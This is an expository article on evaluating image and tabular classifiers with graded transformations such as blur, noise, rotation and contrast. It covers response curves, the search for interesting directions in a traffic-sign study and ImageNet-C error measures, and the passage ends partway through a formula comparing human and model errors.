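# Testing machine learning models with graded semantic transformations

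## What a transformation family is and how it becomes a test curve

A semantic transformation is a change to an input that a person can name and recognise, such as blurring a photograph, adding hiss to a recording or rotating a picture of a road sign. Researchers use these changes to test machine learning models because cameras, microphones and weather produce many of them when a model is in use. A graded test increases the change a little at each step and records the model's output.

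A classifier is a model that gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1 and answers with the label that scores highest. Suppose a tester blurs a photograph of a dog in four steps and records the classifier's score for "dog" after each step. The figures below are invented to illustrate the terms.

| Width of the blur (pixels) | Strength s | Score for "dog" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.96 | dog |
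| 2 | 0.25 | 0.93 | dog |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | dog |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | sheep |
| 8 | 1 | 0.08 | sheep |

The *strength* s is how much the tester applies the transformation. It usually runs from 0 to 1, whatever unit the transformation is measured in. In the table, s = 1 means a blur 8 pixels wide. At the *identity value*, s = 0, the photograph is unchanged. The blurs at all strengths form a *transformation family*. The photographs, from sharpest to most blurred, make up the *test curve*, and their scores plotted against s make up the *response curve*. For a thousand photographs instead of one, the tester would plot accuracy, the share of right answers.

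Many benchmarks keep only a few points of such a curve. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 kinds of damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, each at five fixed strengths, called *severity levels*. Five points are enough to compare models, but not to find exactly where an answer flips between two levels, as it does somewhere between 4 and 6 pixels in the table.

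### The construction

*Diagnostic Curves for Black Box Models* (Inouye, Liu and colleagues, 2019, revised 2020) starts with tables of numbers. For a loan application, a tester can raise the applicant's age or the loan's duration and plot the model's score along an axis that anyone can understand. Raising the value of a single pixel in an image means nothing to a reader, so for images, speech and medical scans the paper suggests gradually varying either the inputs of a generative model or a transformation that a domain expert finds meaningful.

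The symbol λₛ denotes a transformation at strength s, where s is between 0 and 1. The transformation takes an input and returns one of the same kind, and λ₀ leaves the input unchanged. In the paper's rotation example, s = 0 is 0 degrees and s = 1 is 180 degrees, so s = 0.5 is 90 degrees.

Now put k transformations in a fixed order. Their *composition* applies the first at strength s₁, hands the result to the second at strength s₂, and so on to the last. With λ⁽ʲ⁾(x; s) for the j-th transformation of x at strength s, this reads

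Λ(x; s₁, …, sₖ) = λ⁽ᵏ⁾( … λ⁽²⁾( λ⁽¹⁾(x; s₁); s₂ ) … ; sₖ ).

Several strengths give many ways of moving away from the starting photograph, and a *direction* picks one of them. It is a list of k numbers v = (v₁, …, vₖ), none of them negative, which says in what proportions the strengths rise together. The test curve from an input x₀ is then

t → Λ(x₀; tv), with t running from 0 to 1.

Suppose the first transformation is a blur of up to 8 pixels, the second is a rotation of up to 180 degrees, and v = (0.6, 0.8). Halfway along the curve, at t = 0.5, the strengths are 0.3 and 0.4, so the image is blurred by 2.4 pixels and then rotated by 72 degrees.

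Inouye and colleagues require v to have length 1 (the squares of its entries add up to 1), which makes directions comparable. But two transformations in equal shares then reach a strength of only 0.71 each at the end of the curve, and five reach only 0.45, so no curve reaches the point where all transformations are at their maximum. A tester who wants to test that point has to set the maxima higher or let t go past 1.

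The construction only requires a model that answers queries, so it works for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) as well as for a neural network. The transformations can also be arbitrarily complicated. The plot shows the model's own output at each point, whereas a popular group of explanation methods fits a simpler model around one input. The quality of that fit is often unknown, and it tends to hold only near that input. Finding a direction worth plotting requires a search, and the same authors' test of a traffic-sign classifier shows one way to do it.

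All of this depends on λ₀, the setting at t = 0, where every strength is zero. Every curve, whatever its direction, therefore starts at x₀, a real example for which the tester already has the model's output. Only t changes along the curve, while the model and the photograph stay the same. If the score for "dog" drops from 0.96 to 0.30 as blur increases, the blur caused the drop. Comparing accuracy on sunny and foggy photographs doesn't show that fog caused a difference, because the foggy photographs may also show other places and other dogs.

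The inference is reliable only if the software leaves the input unchanged at the identity value. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that they save their altered images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has a little compression damage. Comparing it with an original that skipped the saving step measures both effects at once. An easy fix is to pass the unchanged photograph through the same step and start the curve there.

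### Zero blur and growing noise

Gaussian blur, the usual kind, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights follow a bell curve,

G(x, y; σ) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp( −(x² + y²) / 2σ² ),

where x and y are distances from the pixel and σ, the standard deviation, is the width of the blur. The formula divides by σ², so it has no value at σ = 0, exactly where the curve should begin. The gap is visible in Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, a method for proving that a model's answer holds over a range of strengths: their weight formula requires a positive width, while the transformation they define from it also admits zero.

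Mathematically, zero blur can be defined as a limit. As σ shrinks toward zero, the weight concentrates on the central pixel and the average approaches that pixel's value. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (Lindeberg, 2023) gives an equivalent description of blur as diffusion, in which brightness spreads through the picture as heat spreads through a plate. Zero blur is then the initial condition, before any spreading.

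A program needs a separate rule, "if s = 0, return the input", and it also needs care just above zero. The obvious method evaluates the bell curve at whole-pixel distances and uses the results as weights. For very narrow blurs, as *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) explains, those weights can add up to far more than 1, which changes even a uniform grey picture. At σ = 0.2 pixels the central weight alone is 1/(2π × 0.04), or about 4, so a uniform grey of 0.2 comes out at 0.8. Dividing the weights by their sum fixes this, but it does not make the narrowest blurs accurate in every other respect. Lindeberg found the sampled bell curve a very good approximation only from a width of roughly one pixel upwards, so the start of a blur curve may be less reliable than the rest.

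OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, can still blur an image when the blur width is set to zero. According to docs.rs' *Function opencv::imgproc::gaussian_blur*, when both the horizontal and vertical widths are zero, the function computes them from the size of the averaging window. A thread on the library's forum, *Sigma computation in getGaussianKernel*, quotes the formula σ = 0.3 × ((size − 1) × 0.5 − 1) + 0.8, which gives σ = 2.0 for an 11-pixel window. A tester who passes 0 and expects the original photograph gets a visibly blurred one, so the response curve starts from the wrong place.

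Noise raises a different difficulty, because it is random. Li and colleagues model a semantic transformation as a deterministic function of the input and a parameter, and noise fits that description only if the tester draws one random pattern n, keeps it, and lets its size grow:

λₛ(x) = x + s · a · n,

where a is the largest amount of noise in the test. Neighbouring points on the curve are then neighbouring pictures. Let n have a typical size of 1 per pixel. Between noise levels of 0.10 and 0.11 each pixel moves by a typical amount of 0.01. With a fresh pattern at each level, the same two pictures differ by about 0.15 per pixel (the square root of 0.10² + 0.11²), and the difference does not vanish however close together the levels lie. A dip in the score could then come from the extra noise or from an unlucky draw, and the plot cannot tell the two apart.

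Hendrycks and Dietterich ran into this problem in their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, which consists of short sequences of slightly altered images. In most sequences, each frame alters the one before it, and they count how often the model's answer changes from frame to frame. The noise frames don't build on one another, so they compare each one with the clean image instead. This is a good measure of stability, but it doesn't produce a curve. Keeping the noise pattern fixed makes the result depend on a single random draw. Tracing a full curve for each of several patterns and averaging the curves reduces this dependence. The same applies to any transformation with a random component. Fog, for example, has to thicken along each curve while keeping its shape.

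### The order of the transformations

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.4 on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Raising the contrast by a factor of 1.5 and then adding 0.1 of brightness gives 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.70. Adding the brightness first gives (0.4 + 0.1) × 1.5 = 0.75, because the contrast step then multiplies the added brightness too.

A difference of 0.05 can grow when pixel values reach the ends of the scale. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) clip the result of each brightness or contrast change to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.7 and 0.9. A contrast factor of 1.5 pushes both past 1, so both are clipped to 1. Darkening by 0.3 then leaves both at 0.7, and the detail between them is lost. Darkening first gives 0.4 and 0.6, which the contrast step spreads to 0.6 and 0.9, making the detail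 clearer than it was originally.

Hsiung and colleagues treat the order of the changes as another choice for the attacker. They used an algorithm to learn the most damaging order for a set of changes. Compared with random orders, the learned order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and by 7 per cent on ImageNet. *GSmooth* (2022) notes that most semantic transformations, not only brightness and contrast, do not commute, meaning that swapping them changes the result.

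Five transformations can be applied in 120 different orders, and a test curve uses one of them, so the order is part of the definition of Λ. When the inputs come from a camera, a sensible order is the one in which the effects physically occur: scene lighting, lens blur, sensor noise, and then file compression.

### Large changes and small perturbations

Most research on deliberately misleading inputs has used a different kind of change, in which the attacker adds a pattern δ to the image. The attacker can choose δ freely at every pixel but must keep its overall size below a small limit b. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than b, which is often set to 8/255, or about 0.03. Robustness in this sense is the model's accuracy under the worst such pattern.

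The two kinds of change differ in size and in number of choices. Adding 0.1 of brightness moves every pixel by three times that budget, so a guarantee for the small budget does not cover it, although anyone still sees the same dog. An attacker who changes pixels individually can set all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, while a person who brightens it sets only one. Li and colleagues report that an attacker who picks brightness changes at random within ±40 per cent lowers a leading ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4 to 21.8 per cent. Hsiung and colleagues found that a model trained to withstand pixel-bounded patterns remained fragile under changes of hue, contrast or rotation, and under combinations of them.

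A test curve, by contrast, runs far from the original photograph but covers only a thin line of inputs, so a smooth response along it proves nothing about the inputs on either side. The small budget is also more convenient than large changes, because if nobody can see the change, nobody has to ask whether the right answer is still the same. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier tests kept to nearly imperceptible changes because they lacked detailed requirements for larger ones.

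### The label-preserving range and natural families

The *label-preserving range* is the set of strengths at which the right answer is the same as for the unchanged input. A changed answer counts as an error only within this range. Suppose people still recognise the dog at a blur of 6 pixels (s = 0.75) but see a pale smudge at 8 pixels (s = 1). Answering "sheep" at s = 0.75 is then a mistake. At s = 1, a low score for "dog" is not evidence against the model, and a confident "dog" would be more surprising.

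The range over which a transformation preserves the correct label depends on the input and the task, not on the model. An upside-down stop sign is still a stop sign, but a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, and a left-arrow sign points right. The range can also have gaps. An 8 on its side is doubtful as a digit, but after a half turn it is an 8 again. The range also varies between images. Hu and colleagues observe that brightening helps people see what is in a dark image but makes objects in a bright one harder to see. A single limit for a whole collection is therefore an approximation, which they estimated from experiments with about 2,000 people.

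Within the range they distinguish two requirements. First, the model should be as accurate on the changed images as on the originals, which a tester can check only with labelled images. Second, the model should give the same answer before and after the change, which a tester can check without labels. A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. For example, if blur makes it miss one dog it had recognised and recognise another it had missed, its accuracy stays the same although two answers have changed. Both requirements compare the model with its own behaviour on the originals, so a model that calls the dog a sheep at every strength, including s = 0, meets both. The tester therefore has to check the accuracy at s = 0 separately.

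Some domains already have transformation families suited to this kind of test. A family is *natural* when its strength has an established meaning in the domain, when zero strength leaves the input unchanged, and when people can judge how strong the transformation can get before the right answer changes. Rotation, measured in degrees, meets all three conditions. Contrast needs a small adjustment because a contrast factor of 1, rather than 0, leaves an image unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore write the factor as eᵏ, so that k = 0 changes nothing.

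Other families have no natural scale, so researchers have to construct one. *CNS-Bench* (2025) alters images with adjustable "sliders" for changes such as snow or a cartoon look, and relied on human judgements to establish how visible the change was at each setting. The change was clearly identifiable in 24 per cent of the images at a setting of 1.0 and in 84 per cent at 2.5. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its changes with text prompts and finds the ranges of a normalised strength scale over which the model's answer provably stays the same. In one example, the prompt "round" is applied to a photograph of a samosa, and at higher strengths the model's answer changes to "gyoza", a kind of dumpling. Whether that is an error depends on whether a person would still see a samosa at that strength, which the normalised scale does not show.

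## A traffic-sign classifier probed with five transformations at once

Inouye, Leqi and colleagues (2020) used this construction to probe a convolutional network that classifies German traffic signs. Their paper, *Automated Dependence Plots*, is the conference version of the one that introduced the construction. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies small pattern detectors across the whole image. They trained theirs on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which contains more than 50,000 photographs in 43 classes, taken in varying light and weather. Researchers still use the benchmark for experiments on small networks, for example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

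The network classified 97 per cent of the test images correctly. *Traffic Sign Classification Using Deep Inception Based Convolutional Networks* (Haloi, 2015) had reported 99.81 per cent with a design that included layers meant to cope with shifted, turned or resized signs, so findings about the 97 per cent network may not apply to stronger classifiers. Accuracy on a test set without rotated signs does not measure how a classifier handles a sign that hangs crooked, which is the kind of behaviour the study was meant to examine.

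They applied five transformations to a stop sign: rotation, blur, brightening, desaturation (fading the colour towards grey) and increased contrast. They then searched all the directions that mix these five for the one along which the model's output changes most, the one along which it changes least, and the one along which the change reverses most strongly.

### Scoring a curve

The method extends the *partial dependence plot*, which the software article *pdp* describes as a graph of how a model's predictions depend on a few chosen inputs. To draw one for age in a loan model, an analyst sets every applicant's age to 20, averages the model's scores, then repeats this for 21, and so on. A graph of one applicant's scores, rather than the average, is an *individual conditional expectation plot*. A response curve is this kind of single-example plot, with transformation strength on the horizontal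 axis instead of age.

A hundred loan applicants with seven numerical features each give 700 such plots, and somebody has to look through them for the odd ones. Pairs of features would give 2,100 more, and there is no limit to the number of slanted directions, in which several features change in fixed proportions. Inouye and colleagues therefore score each curve by how interesting it is and have a program search for the highest score. *PDPilot*, a later tool from Northeastern University, also ranks and filters plots but leaves more of the inspection to the analyst. Its developers studied how seven practitioners used it.

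Partial dependence plots vary one input and hold all others constant, even those that would change with it. For example, lowering an applicant's age by ten years leaves their length of employment the same. *Causal Dependence Plots* addresses this weakness with a separate model of cause and effect. Image transformations avoid the problem for single pixels, since desaturation changes all of them consistently. But the problem recurs among the transformations themselves, because fog lowers contrast and sharpness together. A direction can mix the two, but the search picks the proportions that give the highest number, which may differ from those in fog.

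Inouye and colleagues call the number a *utility* and define it in two ways. Let f(t) be the model's score at point t of the curve. The first utility measures the distance from a comparison model g:

U = ∫₀¹ ( f(t) − g(t) )² dt.

The tester chooses g. It can be an older model that experts have already checked, or a simplified explanation of f. If it is an explanation, the curve leads to the place where the explanation is most wrong. In one test, f predicted whether convicts would reoffend, and g was the same model with the person's race switched. The effect of time served on the risk score differed by race, and the bias changed direction along the curve.

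The other utility measures the distance from a whole class H of permitted curves:

U = min over h in H of ∫₀¹ ( f(t) − h(t) )² dt.

Here the program first finds the permitted curve h closest to f and then measures the difference between them. If H contains all straight lines, the first step is ordinary linear regression, and the utility is high for strongly bent curves. If H contains all curves no steeper than some limit L, a high utility suggests sudden jumps.

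For the stop sign, the *least constant* curve is the one farthest from the constant set by the model's score for the unchanged sign, and the *most constant* curve is the one closest to it. For the *least monotonic* curve, H contains every curve that only rises or only falls, with level stretches allowed. *Isotonic regression* finds the closest such curve. To fit a falling curve, it goes through the scores from left to right, and wherever a score is higher than the one before, it replaces both with their average. If that average is still higher than the value to its left, it averages that value in too, and continues until no score is higher than the one before it.

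Suppose the scores for "stop" at five rotation angles are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. With only five points, we can use the average score in place of the integral.

| t | Rotation | Score | Squared distance from 0.9 | Closest falling curve | Squared distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 45° | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 90° | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
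| 0.75 | 135° | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 180° | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.234 | | 0.052 |

The first rise is from 0.1 to 0.3, so isotonic regression replaces both scores with their average, 0.2. The next score, 0.8, is higher than 0.2, so all three scores are replaced with their average, 0.4. This is below the preceding score of 0.5, so the fit is finished. The closest rising curve (0.45 four times, then 0.8) is further from the scores, at 0.070, so the utility for "least monotonic" is the falling curve's distance, 0.052.

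A curve that falls steadily through 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 has a distance of 0.284 from the constant, more than the rotation curve's 0.234. Its distance from the closest falling curve, however, is 0. A search for the least constant direction would therefore select the steady fall, while a search for the least monotonic one would select the rotation.

In lending, a dip in a response curve can be a fault in itself, since a higher income should not lower an applicant's score. The researchers trained several loan models, all with accuracies close to 62 per cent, and compared the least monotonic curve of each. Only the gradient-boosted trees' worst curve was nearly monotonic, which was a reason to prefer them despite the similar accuracies. Nobody has a comparable expectation about rotated stop signs, so a high utility there only marks a curve as worth looking at.

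### The search for a direction

The search has to work without any knowledge of the model's interior, so it can only try directions and compare their utilities. The authors' method, *greedy coordinate pairs*, changes two entries of the direction v at a time:

1. Score the five curves that use a single transformation, and keep the best. If that is contrast, v has a 1 for contrast and 0 for the rest.
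2. Pick two transformations i and j and an angle θ from a fixed grid: 0, π/M, 2π/M and so on up to π. Replace vᵢ with vᵢ cos θ − vⱼ sin θ, and vⱼ with vᵢ sin θ + vⱼ cos θ. The other three entries stay as they are.
3. Do this for every pair and every angle, skip any direction that mixes more than D transformations, and score the curves that remain. Move to the best one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no change improves the utility.

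The turn by θ acts on the list of strengths, not on the picture. The method is "greedy" because each round takes the best immediate improvement and never goes back, so it can stop at a direction that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant mixture. The limit D keeps the result readable, because a curve that mixes two changes is easier to understand than one that mixes five.

With a coarse grid of M = 4, a search that starts from contrast and turns it towards brightness produces these candidates:

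| Angle θ | Contrast | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

The last two have a negative strength, although the paper defines strengths only between 0 and 1. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a rule for negative strengths. The grid suits the loan data, where a curve is a straight line that runs both ways from the applicant. Since v and −v describe the same line, half a circle of angles covers every line. A transformation curve, however, starts at the unchanged image and runs only one way.

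A tester has to decide how to handle negative strengths before using the method on images. They make sense for some transformations, since a negative rotation turns the traffic sign the other way and negative brightening darkens it, but a negative blur has no obvious meaning. The simplest rule is to discard directions with negative entries, but then the program must also try each pair in both orders. If the search starts from brightness and takes contrast as i, the formula gives contrast a strength of −sin θ, which is negative at every angle between 0 and π. If the program tried only that order, the rule would discard every mixture of the two.

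The cost in calls to the model is easy to estimate. Five transformations form 10 pairs, and a grid has M + 1 angles. With P points on each curve and R rounds, the search needs at most

P × ( 5 + 10 × (M + 1) × R )

calls. For 50 points, steps of 15 degrees (M = 12) and three rounds, that makes 50 × (5 + 390) = 19,750 calls, or 39,250 if the program tries both orders. The true number is lower, since turning a pair of zeros changes nothing and the limit D rules out many candidates. A complete grid with 11 strengths per transformation would need 161,051. If D is 2, however, a tester hardly needs the search. The same 15-degree steps give only 55 directions with no negative entries, and scoring them all takes 2,750 calls.

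On a random forest trained on the loan data, the search found a curve with a utility of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random directions reached 0.0007. The authors also built synthetic models whose best direction they knew in advance. The search found that direction in 100 per cent of trials when the curve could change one feature, 97 per cent with up to two and 98 per cent with up to three. In the few failures, the best curve was harder to identify, for example because it was almost flat.

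These results are good, but neither test used images or composed transformations. The synthetic models were also fairly easy, because they were constrained so that the right directions had a utility above a threshold and the others had almost none, as described in the appendix. With five image transformations, several directions may be about equally interesting, and it is unclear how often the search would then return one that isn't the best.

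### The three curves

The least constant direction raised contrast and brightness together. The authors expected this, because the combination gradually removes almost all information about the sign.

In an invented example, a sign's red plate has a green value of 0.15 and its white letters have one of 0.9. Brightening adds 0.4, the contrast step then doubles every value, and the software cuts off anything above 1. Neither change alone makes the plate and letters equal in green, but together they bring both to 1.

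| Change | Plate | Letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Brightening only | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Contrast only | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Brightening, then contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Contrast, then brightening | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

After the image is brightened and its contrast is then changed, the letters can no longer be distinguished from the plate. They would have stayed visible at every step if the tester had varied one transformation at a time. Changes of brightness, contrast and colour are *photometric*. PyTorch's *Illustration of transforms* says that such transformations alter an image's appearance "while preserving its geometric structure", but this holds only until the pixel values reach the end of the scale.

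This curve is the weakest of the three as evidence about the network. A person could not read the sign at the curve's far end either, so the low score there is not an error by the network. The least constant measure is prone to this problem because destroying the image is the surest way to change a model's output. The measure becomes more useful if the tester first limits the strength of each transformation, and of their combinations, to the range that preserves the label.

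The model's score changed least in the direction that reduced saturation and raised contrast. The authors found this surprising, since it suggests that the model ignores colour. The model probably did not need colour much for this stop sign. But a flat curve for a mixture does not prove that each transformation is harmless on its own, since desaturation might lower the score a little while higher contrast raises it again. An equal mixture also reaches only 0.71 of full desaturation, which leaves 29 per cent of the colour in the picture. A cleaner test would be to apply desaturation alone, all the way to grey, and repeat this for other signs.

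Rotation had the least monotonic effect. The network failed when the stop sign was partly rotated and gave the right answer again when the sign was almost upside down. The authors conclude that the network recognises a white horizontal region and ignores the letters.

### Testing the claim about the letters

According to *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020), the main features of road signs are shape, colour, text and icons. A stop sign has an octagonal plate, a red background and the word STOP. The rotation curve helps separate these features because each one looks the same again after a different amount of rotation. The red background looks the same at every angle, a regular octagon repeats every 45 degrees, and a horizontal band repeats only every 180 degrees.

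A network that relied only on colour and outline should therefore have done as well at 45 and 90 degrees as at zero. The tested network failed at intermediate angles and recovered near 180, which is consistent with it using the band, so the evidence so far supports the authors.

But the O and the S in STOP look the same when the sign is turned by 180 degrees. Only their positions change, and convolutional networks often detect a pattern regardless of its exact position. A network that recognised the sign by these two letters would therefore also fail at 90 degrees and recover at 180, so the curve cannot distinguish it from one that responds to a white band.

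The band may not be the whole explanation either. The German no-entry sign is a red disc with a white horizontal bar, so a network that responded only to white bars on red would confuse it with the stop sign. An overall accuracy of 97 per cent does not rule this out. If all 43 classes were the same size, each would hold 2.3 per cent of the images, and the network could misclassify every image in one class and still reach 97 per cent. Separate accuracy figures for stop and no-entry signs would settle whether it confuses them.

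Rotation can also add black corners to the picture. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees leaves the corners of the frame empty, and many programs fill them with black. This doesn't happen at 90 or 180 degrees. If the network failed at 45 degrees but not at 90, the black corners would be a likely cause.

Editing the sign would test the claim about letters more directly. One could replace the word with a plain white bar, paint over it in red, or reorder its letters. If the claim is right, the score would stay high for the bar and the reordered letters and drop for the red paint. The paper reports no such test, but running it would take little work because Inouye and colleagues have published their code, with trained models and a notebook that redraws the traffic-sign figure. Resolution may matter too. At 32 by 32 pixels, the size in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, each letter of STOP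 is only about five pixels wide, and most of what is left of the word may be a white band.

The idea that the network ignores the letters is, for now, a plausible hypothesis about one network and one stop sign. The loan experiment ran its search on 100 randomly chosen applicants per model. Doing the same with 100 stop signs would show whether the recovery near 180 degrees is typical.

### What the tester fixes before the search starts

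Before the search sets the proportions of the mixture, the tester chooses the order of the transformations, the range of each one and the length of the direction. Each of these choices can change which curve ranks first.

The search always applies the transformations in the same order. In the invented example above, brightening followed by contrast erased the letters, while the reverse order left a difference of 0.30. With the reverse order, another direction might have been the least constant.

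The ranges matter at least as much. Rotation runs to 180 degrees here, and the recovery happens near the end. If the tester had stopped at 90 degrees, the example scores would only fall, from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1. The utility for "least monotonic" would then be 0, and the search would have reported a different transformation. Degrees and brightness also have no common unit, so "most sensitive" compares half a turn with the maximum brightening the tester chose, and doubling that maximum can reverse the ranking. One remedy is to end each range where people begin to misread the sign, so that a strength of 1 means about the same loss of legibility for every transformation.

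Even with fixed end points, the spacing between them affects the result, because the integral gives every part of the t axis equal weight. If the tester makes blur strength grow with the square of the blur's width instead of the width itself, the wider half of the blurs takes up three quarters of the axis instead of half and counts for more.

The 2019 version requires the vector of transformation strengths to have length 1, which limits an equal mixture of two transformations to 0.71 of each. This limit still applies in the 2020 version, although that version allows each strength any value from 0 to 1, including full contrast with full brightness. The search starts with one strength at 1 and the rest at 0, then only rotates this vector, so its length stays at 1.

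This affects two of the findings in opposite ways. Contrast and brightness together beat every single transformation at full strength while using less of each, so that result is, if anything, understated. In the search for the most constant curve, the rule can make a mixture look less harmful than it is. If a transformation does most of its damage close to full strength, a mixture containing 0.71 of it stops before most of that damage occurs. The tester could instead stretch each direction until its largest entry is 1, but mixtures would then contain more total change than single transformations, which would give them an advantage in the search for the least constant curve. Because both rules bias the comparison, it makes sense to run both and check whether they find the same directions.

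A program can raise the strength of all five transformations in small steps. Inouye and colleagues also mention removing one letter from a stop sign as a meaningful transformation, but this change has no natural scale because the letter is either there or missing. A tester who wants a curve has to invent the stages in between, for instance by fading the T into the red background, shrinking it, or wiping it away from left to right. All three methods start with STOP and end with the same gap, but halfway along they show a faded T, a small T and half a T. A classifier may respond differently to each, and the utility would then depend on the chosen method as much as on the missing letter. Only the two ends are independent of the tester's choice, so the difference between the scores with and without the letter is the safest result to report.

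## Blur and noise: graded image corruptions compared with human vision

Unlike a missing letter, blur and noise vary on a scale. Blur has a width in pixels, and noise has a size relative to the range from black to white. Both are zero at the identity value, s = 0.

Researchers call image changes such as blur and noise *corruptions*. Early benchmarks applied them at a few fixed strengths. Later ones cover the strengths in between, and use people to decide how far the range should extend.

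### ImageNet-C and its averaged error

The 2019 benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, named ImageNet-C, set the pattern. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the graininess of light itself) and impulse noise (stray pixels)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

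The benchmark applies each of its 15 corruptions to all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at five severity levels, which makes 3.75 million test images. Its rules discourage training on these corruptions, since the aim was to measure how well a model performs on damage it was not trained on.

Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at level s. The *corruption error* compares the model with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

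CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes corruptions comparable, because some are harder than others. Fog, for example, usually hides more of an object than a change of brightness does. The average over all 15 corruptions is the *mean corruption error*, and AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate network, scored 76.7 per cent. On clean photographs it made 55 per cent as many errors as AlexNet (23.9 against 43.5 per cent), so its advantage was smaller on corrupted ones. A second measure, the *relative corruption error*, subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before dividing. By that measure, networks had not become more robust from AlexNet to ResNet.

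Both measures add up results across the five levels, so they don't show the shape of the response curve. The entries in this invented example are error rates in per cent.

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 250 |
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 200 |
| Model B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 200 |

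Both models have a corruption error of 200/250, or 80 per cent. Their relative corruption errors are also equal, at (200 − 100)/(250 − 150), or 100 per cent. But model A gets worse at every step, while model B is unaffected up to level 3 and then gets sharply worse. Model B is the better choice if the camera will never be exposed to corruption beyond level 3, and model A is better if it has to work in the worst conditions.

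The average also depends on the highest level included. Suppose people can no longer recognise the objects at level 5, so errors there should not count. Without that level, the corruption errors are 150/190 (79 per cent) for model A and 120/190 (63 per cent) for model B, so the models no longer tie. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how much corruption people can tolerate before they stop recognising the objects.

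### Human recognition under noise and blur

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how well people in a darkened laboratory recognised distorted images. They ran twelve experiments, one for each kind of distortion, with three to six people in each and 82,880 trials in total. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterned noise that interrupts further visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so random clicking would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. The short display was meant to keep the comparison with neural networks fair, because the networks process an image in a single pass, while people with more time can reconsider it.

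The blurs ranged from 0 to 40 pixels in width. The noise was uniform, so every value between −w and w was equally likely, and the width w took eight values from 0 to 0.9. The researchers recorded these settings as the strength of each corruption and did not measure how different the pictures looked.

Before adding noise, the researchers converted every picture to greyscale and reduced its contrast to 30 per cent. This keeps all pixel values between 0.35 and 0.65, so noise of up to ±0.35 never needs clipping. At ±0.9, clipping affected 44 per cent of the pixels. Participants therefore saw a pale grey picture even at w = 0, and comparing a noisy picture with the colour original would mix the effects of removing colour, reducing contrast and adding noise.

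People and three well-known networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better at low contrast and much better under noise and blur. As the signal weakened, the networks gave a few answers more and more often. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. A test curve that started from a photograph of a bottle would have wrongly suggested that this network handled noise very well, so a tester needs curves from several classes.

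The same researchers then trained networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, but the skill rarely carried over to others. Some networks were trained on every distortion except either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels), which look much alike to people. These networks recognised only 11 to 14 per cent of pictures with the noise they had not seen, while networks trained on that noise recognised more than 70 per cent. A good response curve for one kind of noise is therefore poor evidence about another.

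By 2021, the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets of altered images tested in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The study compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials on 17 sets of images, twelve of them graded. The largest gains came from more training data. Some of the leading models had learned from hundreds of millions of images, compared with about one million for a standard ImageNet network. The more strongly a model was trained against small, deliberately misleading pixel patterns, the more random degradation reduced its accuracy.

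People remained ahead on five sets. Four were single changes, such as sketches and silhouettes, and the fifth was blur, the only graded family among them.

Equal accuracy does not mean that people and models fail on the same pictures. To check this, the 2021 study showed exactly the same images to several people and computed the *error consistency*

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

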